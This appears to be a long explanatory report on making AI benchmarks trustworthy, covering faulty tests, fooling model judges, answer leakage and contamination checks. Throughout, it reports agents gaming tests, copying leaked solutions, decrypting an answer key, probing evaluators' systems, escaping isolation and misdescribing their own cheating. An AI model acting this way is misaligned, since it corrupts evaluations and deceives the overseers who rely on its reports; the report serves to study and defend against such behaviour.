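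The 53 faulty sets of tests also show that this method still needs people. *SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven models on writing tests, and on average their tests caught only 39.8% of realistic wrong patches. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote tests that exposed the original bug and accepted the correct repair for only 10.2% of items. GPT-5's task in SWE-ABS was easier because it had access to the correct repair.

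Designers can also use deliberate faults to measure how well their existing tests catch errors. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) inserted small faults into 46 correct designs from RTLLM, a benchmark in which models write computer chip designs. For 72% of the designs, the benchmark's tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults. For three designs the tests caught none, and in two of those the missed faults included one that reversed a main output.

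Bhadra couldn't audit another benchmark, NVIDIA's CVDP, because NVIDIA withholds the correct designs to prevent contamination. Secrecy therefore also stops outsiders from testing a benchmark by planting faults in its correct solutions.

### What model judges can and can't do

A model judge can attempt to mark work that fixed rules can't, such as GDPval's legal memos, and costs much less than expert reviewers. It can also recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

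Model judges can be less accurate than rules where both are available. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule in Gupta and Joshi's review had a false-fail rate of 10.4% and no false passes. A model judge had a false-fail rate of 16.2% and a false-pass rate of 33.6%. By the formula above, the rule would preserve about 90% of the true gap between two models, and the judge only about 50%.

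Judges also have biases unrelated to whether an answer is right. *ADVERSA* (2026) cites research showing that they favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own output. A designer can show each pair of answers in both orders and use a judge from a different developer, but the preference for length is harder to correct because a longer answer may be better. Tone can also affect judges, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites a finding that an apologetic opening alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%.

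*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. Its scores were among the best on three benchmarks that used model judges to assess chat replies: a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

Other judges have been easier to fool. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers submitted a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening like "Thought Process:" in place of an answer. The table shows how often four judges accepted these replies on average.

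| Judge | False passes |
|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% |
| o1 | 6.0% |

The newer and stronger judges did better, but the study found larger judges weren't reliably safer. None of the four is among today's leading models, so current judges may well resist these particular tricks.

Another finding in the review suggests that better judges won't solve every problem. A judge with no reference answer passed 32% of a model's wrong answers at first, but 83% as the model got stronger, presumably because the wrong answers became more convincing. This would greatly inflate the stronger model's score. Giving the judge a reference answer to compare with the reply should help.

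The second finding is that nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes, so a panel can easily agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Averaging n votes whose errors have a correlation of r is equivalent to averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, so a correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine votes to two.

### A rule first, then a judge

A designer can combine the two methods by accepting every answer that a fixed rule marks correct and sending only the rest to a judge. This suits rules like Huang and colleagues' mathematics checkers, which rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones.

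In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the correct answer is a list of four pairs of numbers. A strict program rejected a correct reply because the reply marked each pair as a separate answer. Two looser programs accepted it, as did o3 acting as a judge. But o3 also gave credit to replies that included only some of the required solutions, so it makes sense to try the looser rules before using a judge.

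Whether the judge helps depends on how often it accepts wrong answers. Suppose the rule has no false passes but rejects 14% of correct answers, and the judge accepts 60% of those. The false-fail rate falls by 0.14 × 0.6 = 8.4 percentage points, to 5.6%. The judge also grades every wrong answer, because the rule rejects them all. If it accepts more than 8.4% of them, the factor 1 − a − b is smaller than with the rule alone, and the combined scorer is worse at separating models.

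In Huang and colleagues' tests, the mixed design accepted about three percentage points more of the correct answers than the rule alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. A model they trained with the mixed design averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with the rule alone.

They then trained a judge specifically to mark answers. It was more accurate on a fixed set of replies, but a model trained against it learned to produce patterns that the judge wrongly accepted. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore poor evidence that it will correctly mark answers from a model trained to score well with it. Benchmark designers don't train the models they test, but the models' developers may have used similar judges in training.

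The mixed design also reduces the amount of human checking needed. The rule accepts most of the correct answers, so people can concentrate on answers that only the judge accepted, where most false passes will be.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

Code can pass thorough tests and still be unacceptable to its maintainers. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told the source. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them.

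METR used that 68% as the standard, so a model whose changes the maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. By this measure, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the problem, which the tests should have caught.

METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. The 68% figure is also imprecise, since with 47 changes its standard error is about seven points, which METR's error margins leave out.

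FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bases its score on the maintainer's decision. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). The scoring combines fixed rules with model judges.

| What the maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks |
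|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Tests, which a model may first adapt to the names and wording in the agent's code |
| Does it meet the project's build and style rules? | The project's own commands |
| Do the agent's new tests detect the problem? | Running them on the original code, where they must fail |
| Does it alter only what it needs to? | Limits on the files and lines changed, sometimes with a model judge |
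| Is the code readable and consistent with the project? | A model judge with written criteria |

Adapting the tests deals with faults like the one in pylint, where a correct repair failed because its function had a different name. But the model adapting a test could make it too lenient.

A change that fails any "blocker" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets, with more weight on the important ones.

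One task asks the agent to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings, and to use it everywhere. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output is identical, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, these warnings will be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

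One maintainer might block a change that another would accept. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's blockers are partly a matter of taste. Each added blocker also raises the chance of rejecting a good change. If a good change had a 2% chance of wrongly failing each of 20 independent blockers, it would fail at least one 33% of the time.

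Lu and colleagues tried to control both false passes and false failures. Each task's author had to try to pass with a deliberately bad solution, then write a valid solution that differed from the reference and check whether it failed. They report 81% fewer false passes than SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere in the same article they give 81% as the reduction in all scoring errors.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, and puts more weight on thoroughness. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both. This requirement resembles the SymPy item that OpenAI called flawed because its tests covered problems the description didn't mention. Cognition argues that the agent can infer the extra work from the instructions and the code. That seems fair for a second copy of the same bug but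 harder to justify for an unrelated bug, and someone who knows the project has to decide each case.

At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 was 27.8 points, compared with 10.4 on the previous version. Larger tasks could account for much of the increase, so it isn't clear how much the stricter criteria contributed. Cognition has an interest in the results, but its model, SWE-2, fell from third of the eight models on the old version to sixth on the new one.

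Lu and colleagues said they had no plans to publish the tasks, to avoid contamination. Model developers can ask for an evaluation, but outsiders can't submit deliberately bad changes to see whether the criteria catch them.

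## Stopping agents from finding the answer or influencing the scorer

An agent can open files, run programs and often search the web, so it may find the answer during the test or change how the scorer marks its work, even if the items are new or private.

Superconductor, which makes software for working with coding agents, built a benchmark from its own programmers' finished work. Rajendhran's *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench* describes an audit of 339 attempts at ten tasks by 38 combinations of model, harness and settings. In 49 attempts (14%), the agent found the programmers' original solution, which it copied in 32 cases and relied on in the other 17.

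### Answers left in the test environment

Software projects keep a version history, which records every change to the code. When a designer turns an old bug into a test item, the history that comes with the code may still contain later changes, including the fix. According to NIST, users of SWE-bench Verified discovered agents searching this history for information about later changes to the code.

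CAISI then checked its own logs. NIST reports that Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes on some items, but that CAISI found no case where the model had seen the fix for the item it was working on. The leak therefore doesn't seem to have raised CAISI's scores, though the search could have missed cases.

Superconductor's results did change when it removed the later history, blocked access to GitHub and reran the attempts. An agent based on Grok 4.5, which had ranked first after using the original solution in seven attempts, fell to eighth. One of the two agents that then shared first place had never used an original solution. There were only ten tasks, so chance could explain part of the change. Superconductor also has an interest in promoting the custom benchmarks it offers.

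Leaks like this can distort rankings because some agents look for answers much more often than others. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents programming tasks whose version history contained the fix. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never searched for it, but Kimi K3 did on 53% of the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 68%, including unsuccessful searches.

A designer can delete the later history without making the task much less realistic, as long as they keep the earlier history, which programmers use in real work. Answers can also remain in logs, installed software or configuration files (one configuration file contained a Cybench answer), so the designer has to check the whole environment. Even then, *Coding or Cheating* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested still searched for the repair on hard tasks when the environment no longer contained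 it.

### Answers found online

In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 used online write-ups to solve Cybench challenges three times, and o3 did so once. The rate can be far higher on other benchmarks, and also depends on the agent. Wang and colleagues tested several web-searching agents on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, opened a page containing both the question and its answer for about 3% of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of the 100 questions they sampled.

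Claude Opus 4.6's decryption of the BrowseComp answer key was much rarer. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance*, a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that answers came from benchmark material in 11 cases among the 1,266 problems. Most were ordinary leaks, through sources such as papers and blog posts. The model recognised the test and decrypted the key in only two runs.

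The leaks had little effect on the score. Anthropic explains in the model's system card that it blocked them and reran the 11 problems, and the model still got eight right. Losing the other three lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic found three more cases in a single-agent test and marked those answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%. This may have been slightly too harsh, since the model solved most of the rerun problems with the leaks blocked.

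However, the key contained the answers to every problem, so the effect could have been much larger if the model had obtained it in more runs.

### What restricting the network costs

CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents can install software and visit approved sites, according to NIST. Agents had mostly used the internet to install software, though on cybersecurity tasks they also consulted documentation and a database of factorised numbers. A designer can install the software in advance, but the test then no longer measures whether an agent can work out what it needs and install it.

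Blocking the web hides more of an agent's ability when research is part of the work. On MedXpertQA, another set of medical questions, Tongyi Deep Research scored 28.5% without web search and 40.6% with it. Wang and colleagues found that it had come across the answers to only about 1% of the questions, so leaked answers could explain only about one of the 12 points it gained. Blocking the web would have prevented some contamination but also hidden the other 11 or so points.

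Designers can instead block only the sites known to host the answers, as Anthropic did with BrowseComp. This keeps the test more realistic, but someone has to keep updating the list as people post new copies.

Open internet access can also put other people at risk. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Isolation can fail too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, in the same month, its models under test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face.

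### When looking something up is cheating

The BrowseComp benchmark requires agents to search the web, but an agent that finds the answer key hasn't shown that it can find the facts. One way to separate legitimate research from cheating is to ask whether the agent's method would work on a similar problem that isn't in a benchmark. For example, an agent could use a software library's manual to help fix a new bug, but it couldn't look up the fix because none would exist yet.

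That rule doesn't fit every real request. If a library's maintainers have already fixed a bug, a good programmer may just install the new version, and an agent that writes its own repair is wasting time. Phan and colleagues similarly argue that consulting an existing proof may be the right response to an ordinary mathematical request, but is cheating if the user wants to find out whether the agent can prove the theorem itself. A benchmark could therefore allow such lookups if it measures whether users' bugs get fixed, but not if it measures whether the agent can diagnose and repair them independently.

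Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes how to apply this distinction without cutting off the internet. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, a model judge reads the record of every successful attempt. Its instructions include "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent may read documentation or general reference material, but it scores zero if it obtains the reference solution or the expected output, even if it rewrites the answer in its own words.

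Under these rules, an agent that looks for the solution, fails to find it and then solves the task still passes. Phan and colleagues would count the search as cheating. Both approaches are reasonable, because Artificial Analysis measures capability, which a failed search doesn't inflate, while Phan and colleagues measure willingness to cheat.

Some cases will still be difficult, such as a forum post that explains what causes a bug without giving the code to fix it. An agent that found the post would have to write the fix but not diagnose the bug, so a benchmark meant to test both would need a rule about such posts.

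### Keeping the scorer out of reach

An agent can also try to change the tests, the recorded score or the scoring program. All five models in CAISI's SWE-bench Verified logs edited the tests on at least one item, and o4-mini did so on eight. These edits didn't raise any scores, because the harness restored the original tests before scoring.

Restoring the tests doesn't help when the agent's own code exploits them. On five of the 498 items, o4-mini passed by removing checks from the code or adding special handling for the test cases. CAISI found no such solutions from the other four models. Extra hidden tests with different values can catch some of these solutions.

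If the scorer has to run the agent's code, it should do so where the code can't affect the scoring. The latest version of Terminal-Bench runs this code in a separate process with restricted permissions.

Some faults are in the tasks themselves. On CVE-Bench, several models caused the required damage without exploiting the vulnerability that the task specified. These successes were concentrated on a few tasks with loopholes that more than one model found, so fixing those tasks should remove much of the problem.

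Protecting the scorer can make the work less realistic, since programmers can normally run their project's tests. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini hid the tests from agents, the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read but not change the tests restored their performance, but they could still write code that exploited what the tests checked.

### Tasks with no legitimate solution

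A task with no legitimate solution may encourage an agent to look for another way to pass. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it attempted to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, setting off a security alert but doing no damage.

Deleting a file or blocking a site to stop agents from cheating can make a solvable task impossible. Designers can check for this by running a known solution in the final environment, under the same restrictions that the agent will face. A check run before those restrictions are in place isn't enough. Designers therefore need a working solution to every task, which takes time to produce if the tasks don't come with one.

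Researchers can also measure cheating by deliberately making tasks impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench so that they contradict the task description. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agent is told to follow the description, report any faulty tests and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by breaking those instructions.

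ImpossibleBench makes two versions of each task. One changes the result that a test expects, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. For SWE-bench, it also checks that neither the original repair nor the unrepaired code can pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of LiveCodeBench's short programming problems with a changed result. Small changes to the setup had large effects, as the table shows for the versions with contradictory tests.

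| Change to the setup | Benchmark | GPT-5's cheating rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The option to stop also reduced o3's rate from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 and slightly lowered performance on ordinary tasks. Benchmark designers could offer it as a safeguard against broken items they have missed.

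These rates don't show how much cheating inflates ordinary scores, because ImpossibleBench mainly measures what an agent does when honest work can't succeed. Zhong and colleagues also made cheating easier by letting agents edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback after each failure. On SWE-bench Verified, where most tasks have a legitimate solution, CAISI found no case in which GPT-5 had gamed the tests.

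*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with a changed result and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the altered test files had faults such as code that wouldn't run. Such faults could make the cheating rate too low, because an agent can't pass a test that doesn't run unless it edits the file. They could also make the rate too high, if an agent repairs the file and the scorer counts this as cheating. Phan and colleagues similarly object that an agent may treat contradictory tests as a mistake, correct them and openly say so.

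To avoid this ambiguity, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Phan et al., 2026) measures whether agents take shortcuts on tasks that at least appear possible to solve honestly. The tasks cover ten areas, from mathematics to board games, and contain clues that lead to the answer or to another way to cheat. Overall cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone with a faulty test, cheated 7% of the time. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Designers should therefore avoid leaving other agents' attempts in the test environment, unless the benchmark is meant to measure teamwork.

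### Stating what the agent may do

CAISI's Cybench prompts were too vague because they didn't tell agents not to look up walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, the prompts went too far and banned looking up any additional information about the security hole, although human researchers would normally download the software's source code to study it. The new CVE-Bench prompt allows agents to download the code, forbids looking up analyses of the hole and states that attacks that don't use the hole will fail.

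NIST recommends stating only the rules that the evaluator will enforce. An unenforced ban on web searches, for instance, would disadvantage agents that obey it.

Even a clear rule may have little effect on some agents. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Adding a rule about valid methods lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more with the rule than without it. The much larger drop on ImpossibleBench's short problems suggests that the effect depends heavily on the task and the wording.

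The wording of a task can also encourage cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated when working in a team with no earlier work to copy. A designer who explains the scoring should make clear that passing the visible tests isn't enough.

Angulo and colleagues don't count such instructions as protection against contamination because the agent may not obey them, so someone still has to check what it did.

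### Reading the record of each run

A transcript records the agent's actions, their results and often the agent's written reasoning. Reading it can reveal that the agent found an answer instead of working it out, but manual review is slow. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts in one study and notes that many of its transcripts are equivalent to dozens of pages.

Evaluators therefore use language models to find suspicious cases. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, two Claude models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Some agents gave plausible excuses. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following a faulty test by claiming that its code had to stay compatible with an older version.

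CAISI's reviewing models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution, told them whether the agent had passed and showed them examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combined the verdicts of several models. During development, it preferred models that flagged too much, because people could discard false alarms but would never see the cases a lenient model missed.

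Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention the attempts. Every model AISI tested had tried to cheat at least once. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives attempt rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has affected them, but it says the review delays the results.

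Transcripts are also weak evidence about an agent that has escaped its test environment, since the agent may be able to alter them. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to monitor the boundary of the environment separately and to report whether they did so.

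## Checking a score for memorisation and reporting what is known

By the time someone publishes a score, it is too late to choose better items or isolate the test run. A reader who doubts the score can still look for signs of memorisation, and the publisher can state what they did to prevent contamination. The checks a reader can run depend on their access to the model and its training data.

| Check | Access needed | What a positive result suggests |
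|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the items | The training data | The model could have learned from the items |
| Measure how predictable the model finds the items | The model's probability for each token | The items, or similar text, were in the training data |
| Ask the model to fill in a hidden part of an item | Ordinary answers | The model has memorised that item |
| Ask for answers without the question or document | Ordinary answers | The model can answer without doing the task |
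| Compare scores on the items and on a fresh twin set | Ordinary answers, plus new items | The model has an advantage on the older items |

These checks can uncover a problem, but Angulo and colleagues point out that they can't show that a score is clean.

### Searching for items and hiding parts of them

Usually only a model's developer can search its training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search of 1,535 training tasks for overlap with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench and GSM8K. The search covered identical passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning.

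Comparing meanings matters because simple matching misses reworded test items. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4's level. A search covers only the data the developer includes, so a developer who adds new tasks to an existing model has to search that model's earlier training data too.

A checker who lacks access to the training data can hide one of the options in a multiple-choice item and ask the model to fill it in. A long, exact match is hard to explain unless the model has seen the item. OpenAI used a more persistent version of this check when it questioned models about SWE-bench Verified. However, Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* that such methods often miss contaminated items. A model may recognise the right answer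 without being able to recite the wrong options.

A checker can also show a model only the answer options, without the question. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, did this with three small open models and 1,000 items from each of four benchmarks, where guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Benchmark | Accuracy with the question | Accuracy without it |
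|---|---|---|
| ARC | 91.4% | 40.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 83.4% | 26.7% |
| HellaSwag | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| MMLU | 60.2% | 32.5% |

In HellaSwag, models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, so the wrong endings may read less naturally than the right one. The 58.0% therefore shows that models can often answer without the passage, but not that they have memorised the items. Testing a model that predates the benchmark would help separate the two explanations. If it also does well without the passage, the options contain clues.

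Leaving out a document works in a similar way, as in Monteiro and colleagues' test with RepLiQA.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* proposes a less direct check that also needs only ordinary answers. In the baseline version, one copy of a model passes on a multiple-choice question as completely as it can, and another copy answers it. In the noisy version, one or more copies delete details, rewrite the question and add irrelevant text before the last copy answers. Noise shouldn't help, so the paper treats higher accuracy in the noisy version as a sign that fragments of the question have triggered the model's memory of it.

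The paper reports such rises in several models, but they have other possible explanations. Several copies worked on the noisy question and only one on the clean version, and the several copies may have passed on useful hints. The test also used only 100 questions and tried different numbers of copies, so some rises would probably occur by chance.

### CoDeC

Zawalski and colleagues developed a check called CoDeC, which uses the probability a model gives to each token in a text. It doesn't ask the model to answer anything. It has four steps:

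1. Take a benchmark item and calculate the average log-probability of its tokens. A value closer to zero means that the model finds the text more predictable.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of it, and recalculate the average for the original item's tokens.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat this for the other items. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose text became less predictable.

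Suppose an item's average is −2.0 on its own and −1.7 after another item. The extra item helped, raising the average by 0.3. This usually happens with an unfamiliar benchmark, because the extra item shows the model what the items are like. If a different item's average falls from −0.4 to −0.6, that item counts towards the contamination score. Zawalski and colleagues think the average falls because a model trained on the benchmark has already learned its style, and the extra text disrupts the model's recall.

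CoDeC was tested on 13 models whose training data is public, to see how well it separated datasets the models had trained on from newer ones. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen contaminated case higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9%, compared with 75.7% to 89.6% for three older methods.

That test was easier than finding a leaked benchmark. The training datasets were mostly large sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub, whereas many of the unseen ones were benchmarks, so differences in the type of text may have helped to separate them. A leaked benchmark may also be a tiny part of a model's training data. In a better-controlled experiment, Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on chosen datasets, and the scores rose above 90% every time. But fine-tuning gave the models concentrated exposure to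 those datasets, which is easier to detect than a few items in a web crawl.

They treat a score above 80% as a warning and a score between 60% and 80% as ambiguous. They also recommend testing several models on the same benchmark, including an older one that can't have seen it. The comparison matters because CoDeC can fail in several ways:

- GPT-OSS 20B scored over 99% on every dataset. Its training for chat and reasoning makes it try to end the text and start a reply, so extra text lowers its confidence whatever it has seen. It was the only such exception among more than 40 models.
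- Unseen datasets with very varied items can score as high as 60%, because one item says little about the next.
- Added labels such as "Question:" can lower the score even for text the model has trained on.
- Training on similar items also raises the score. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score was high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen.

Larger models tend to have lower CoDeC scores. Llama-Nemotron-Nano 4B had high CoDeC scores on several benchmarks, while the 253-billion-parameter Ultra model stayed below 20% on all of them. Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. But Angulo and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which contamination inflated benchmark scores about 2.5 times as much in an 8-billion-parameter model as in a 1-billion-parameter one. A low CoDeC score for a large model is therefore weak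 evidence that contamination hasn't raised its benchmark score.

### Detecting reworded items

CoDeC gives one score for a whole benchmark. In *DVD*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to identify individual items that a model has seen in reworded form.

Their method samples 50 answers to the same question. For each answer, it takes the 20 tokens the model considered least likely, adds up their log-probabilities and divides the sum by the answer's length. It then calculates how much this figure varies across the 50 answers. The idea is that a model with a partial memory of an item sometimes follows a remembered solution and sometimes produces a new one, so the figure varies more than it would for an unfamiliar item.

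To test this, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite problems from the Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA benchmarks by changing names, settings, numbers or narrative order. They fine-tuned models on the rewritten problems and checked whether DVD could identify the originals. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5 and two kinds of fine-tuning, its AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. Many older methods scored close to chance, and some scored below it on SuperGPQA.

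Liang and colleagues say that DVD consistently beats the other methods, but in their results for the largest model on Omni-MATH, an older method, Min-K%++, outscored DVD by 0.681 to 0.667.

An AUC of about 0.75 isn't high enough to identify leaked items reliably. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have leaked, and the detector's scores for leaked and clean items follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the clean items would catch about 37% of the leaked ones. Of the 127 flagged items, 90 would be clean. The method could still help choose items for closer inspection.

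The method also needs 50 answers per item, and its results depend on the settings. On one model, the AUC ranged from about 0.58 to 0.75 depending on the number of unlikely tokens. Questions with many valid approaches produce more varied answers, which could look like contamination. Liang and colleagues didn't test closed models because they couldn't deliberately contaminate them.

### GSM1k

A twin set can test for memorisation without token probabilities. The designer writes new items that match an existing benchmark as closely as possible and compares a model's scores on the two sets. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues built to match GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

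Zhang and colleagues, who worked at the data company Scale AI, had people write the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed the same number of steps. Other people then solved the new problems without seeing the answers, and the team discarded any with conflicting answers. After a further quality check, 1,375 of the original 2,108 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the team removed another 170 problems to make the two sets more alike, leaving 1,205.

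GSM1k's creators checked in three ways how well it matched GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out the GSM1k problem from a group of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In timed tests, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two models that predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

The check on what the problems look like is convincing, but the evidence on difficulty is weaker. Only 14 people took the timed tests, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. The two old models were GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which probably solved too few problems to reveal much about difficulty.

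Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on GSM1k. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a 13% drop, which may come from an earlier version of the paper. With this many problems, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points at most, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest drops. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new set, but the leading models of the time, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

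Memorisation seems to explain part of the drop in accuracy. Models that gave a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6. But even the affected models could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k.

The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the problems made little difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop in score, and they doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone.

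GSM1k is much less useful for testing models released after these experiments, which ended in July 2024. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a gap between their scores on the two sets. Zhang and colleagues also promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so newer models may have trained on both.

Even before publication, they had to send the problems to companies' servers to test closed models, so they kept a few extra back in case of a leak. This kind of exposure is common. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

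Comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff is a version of the same check that takes fewer resources. But Angulo and colleagues warn that changing the items' format can create or remove a drop in scores between the two periods.

### Whether the gap is larger than chance

Suppose a model gets 78% on 200 public items and 70% on 200 private ones. The 8-point gap looks suspicious, but a model's score would vary even between two sets of equally difficult items. The standard error of the difference is:

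√(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points

Dividing the gap by the standard error gives z = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8. This is below 1.96, the usual threshold for a test at the 5% level, so the result doesn't rule out chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 16.6 points, so the model may have no advantage on the public items or a very large one.

The sets are too small to settle the matter. If the true scores were 78% and 70%, a test with 200 items in each set would detect the gap only about 45% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the number of items needed in each set is:

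(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.78 × 0.22 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.08² ≈ 470

Detecting a gap half as large, such as 74% against 70%, would take almost 2,000 items per set. Adding public items doesn't make up for a small private set. With 50 private items, as in the hold-out set that Epoch AI planned for FrontierMath, the standard error in this example couldn't fall below about 6.5 points.

A checker who compares many models should also expect some false alarms. Even if none of 20 models has an advantage on the public items, there is a good chance that at least one will cross the 5% threshold.

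A gap too large to be due to chance may still only mean that the private items are harder. The best protection is to write all the items together and choose at random which to publish. Any difference in difficulty is then due to chance, which the standard error accounts for. If the sets already exist, the checker can use a model that predates both as a control.

A small gap doesn't prove that the score is clean either, because training on the public items can raise the score on both sets, as it did in the MuSR experiment.

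### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to fine-tune every model on the same material for the task before comparing them, to try to even out how much practice they have had. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has argued for this. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), he called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His 2025 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compares a model that does well to a student who may have "simply crammed better for the test".

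The results come from retrained copies of the models, so the absolute scores don't show how well the released versions work. The ranking is more useful because it suggests which model has the most potential once all of them have been retrained.

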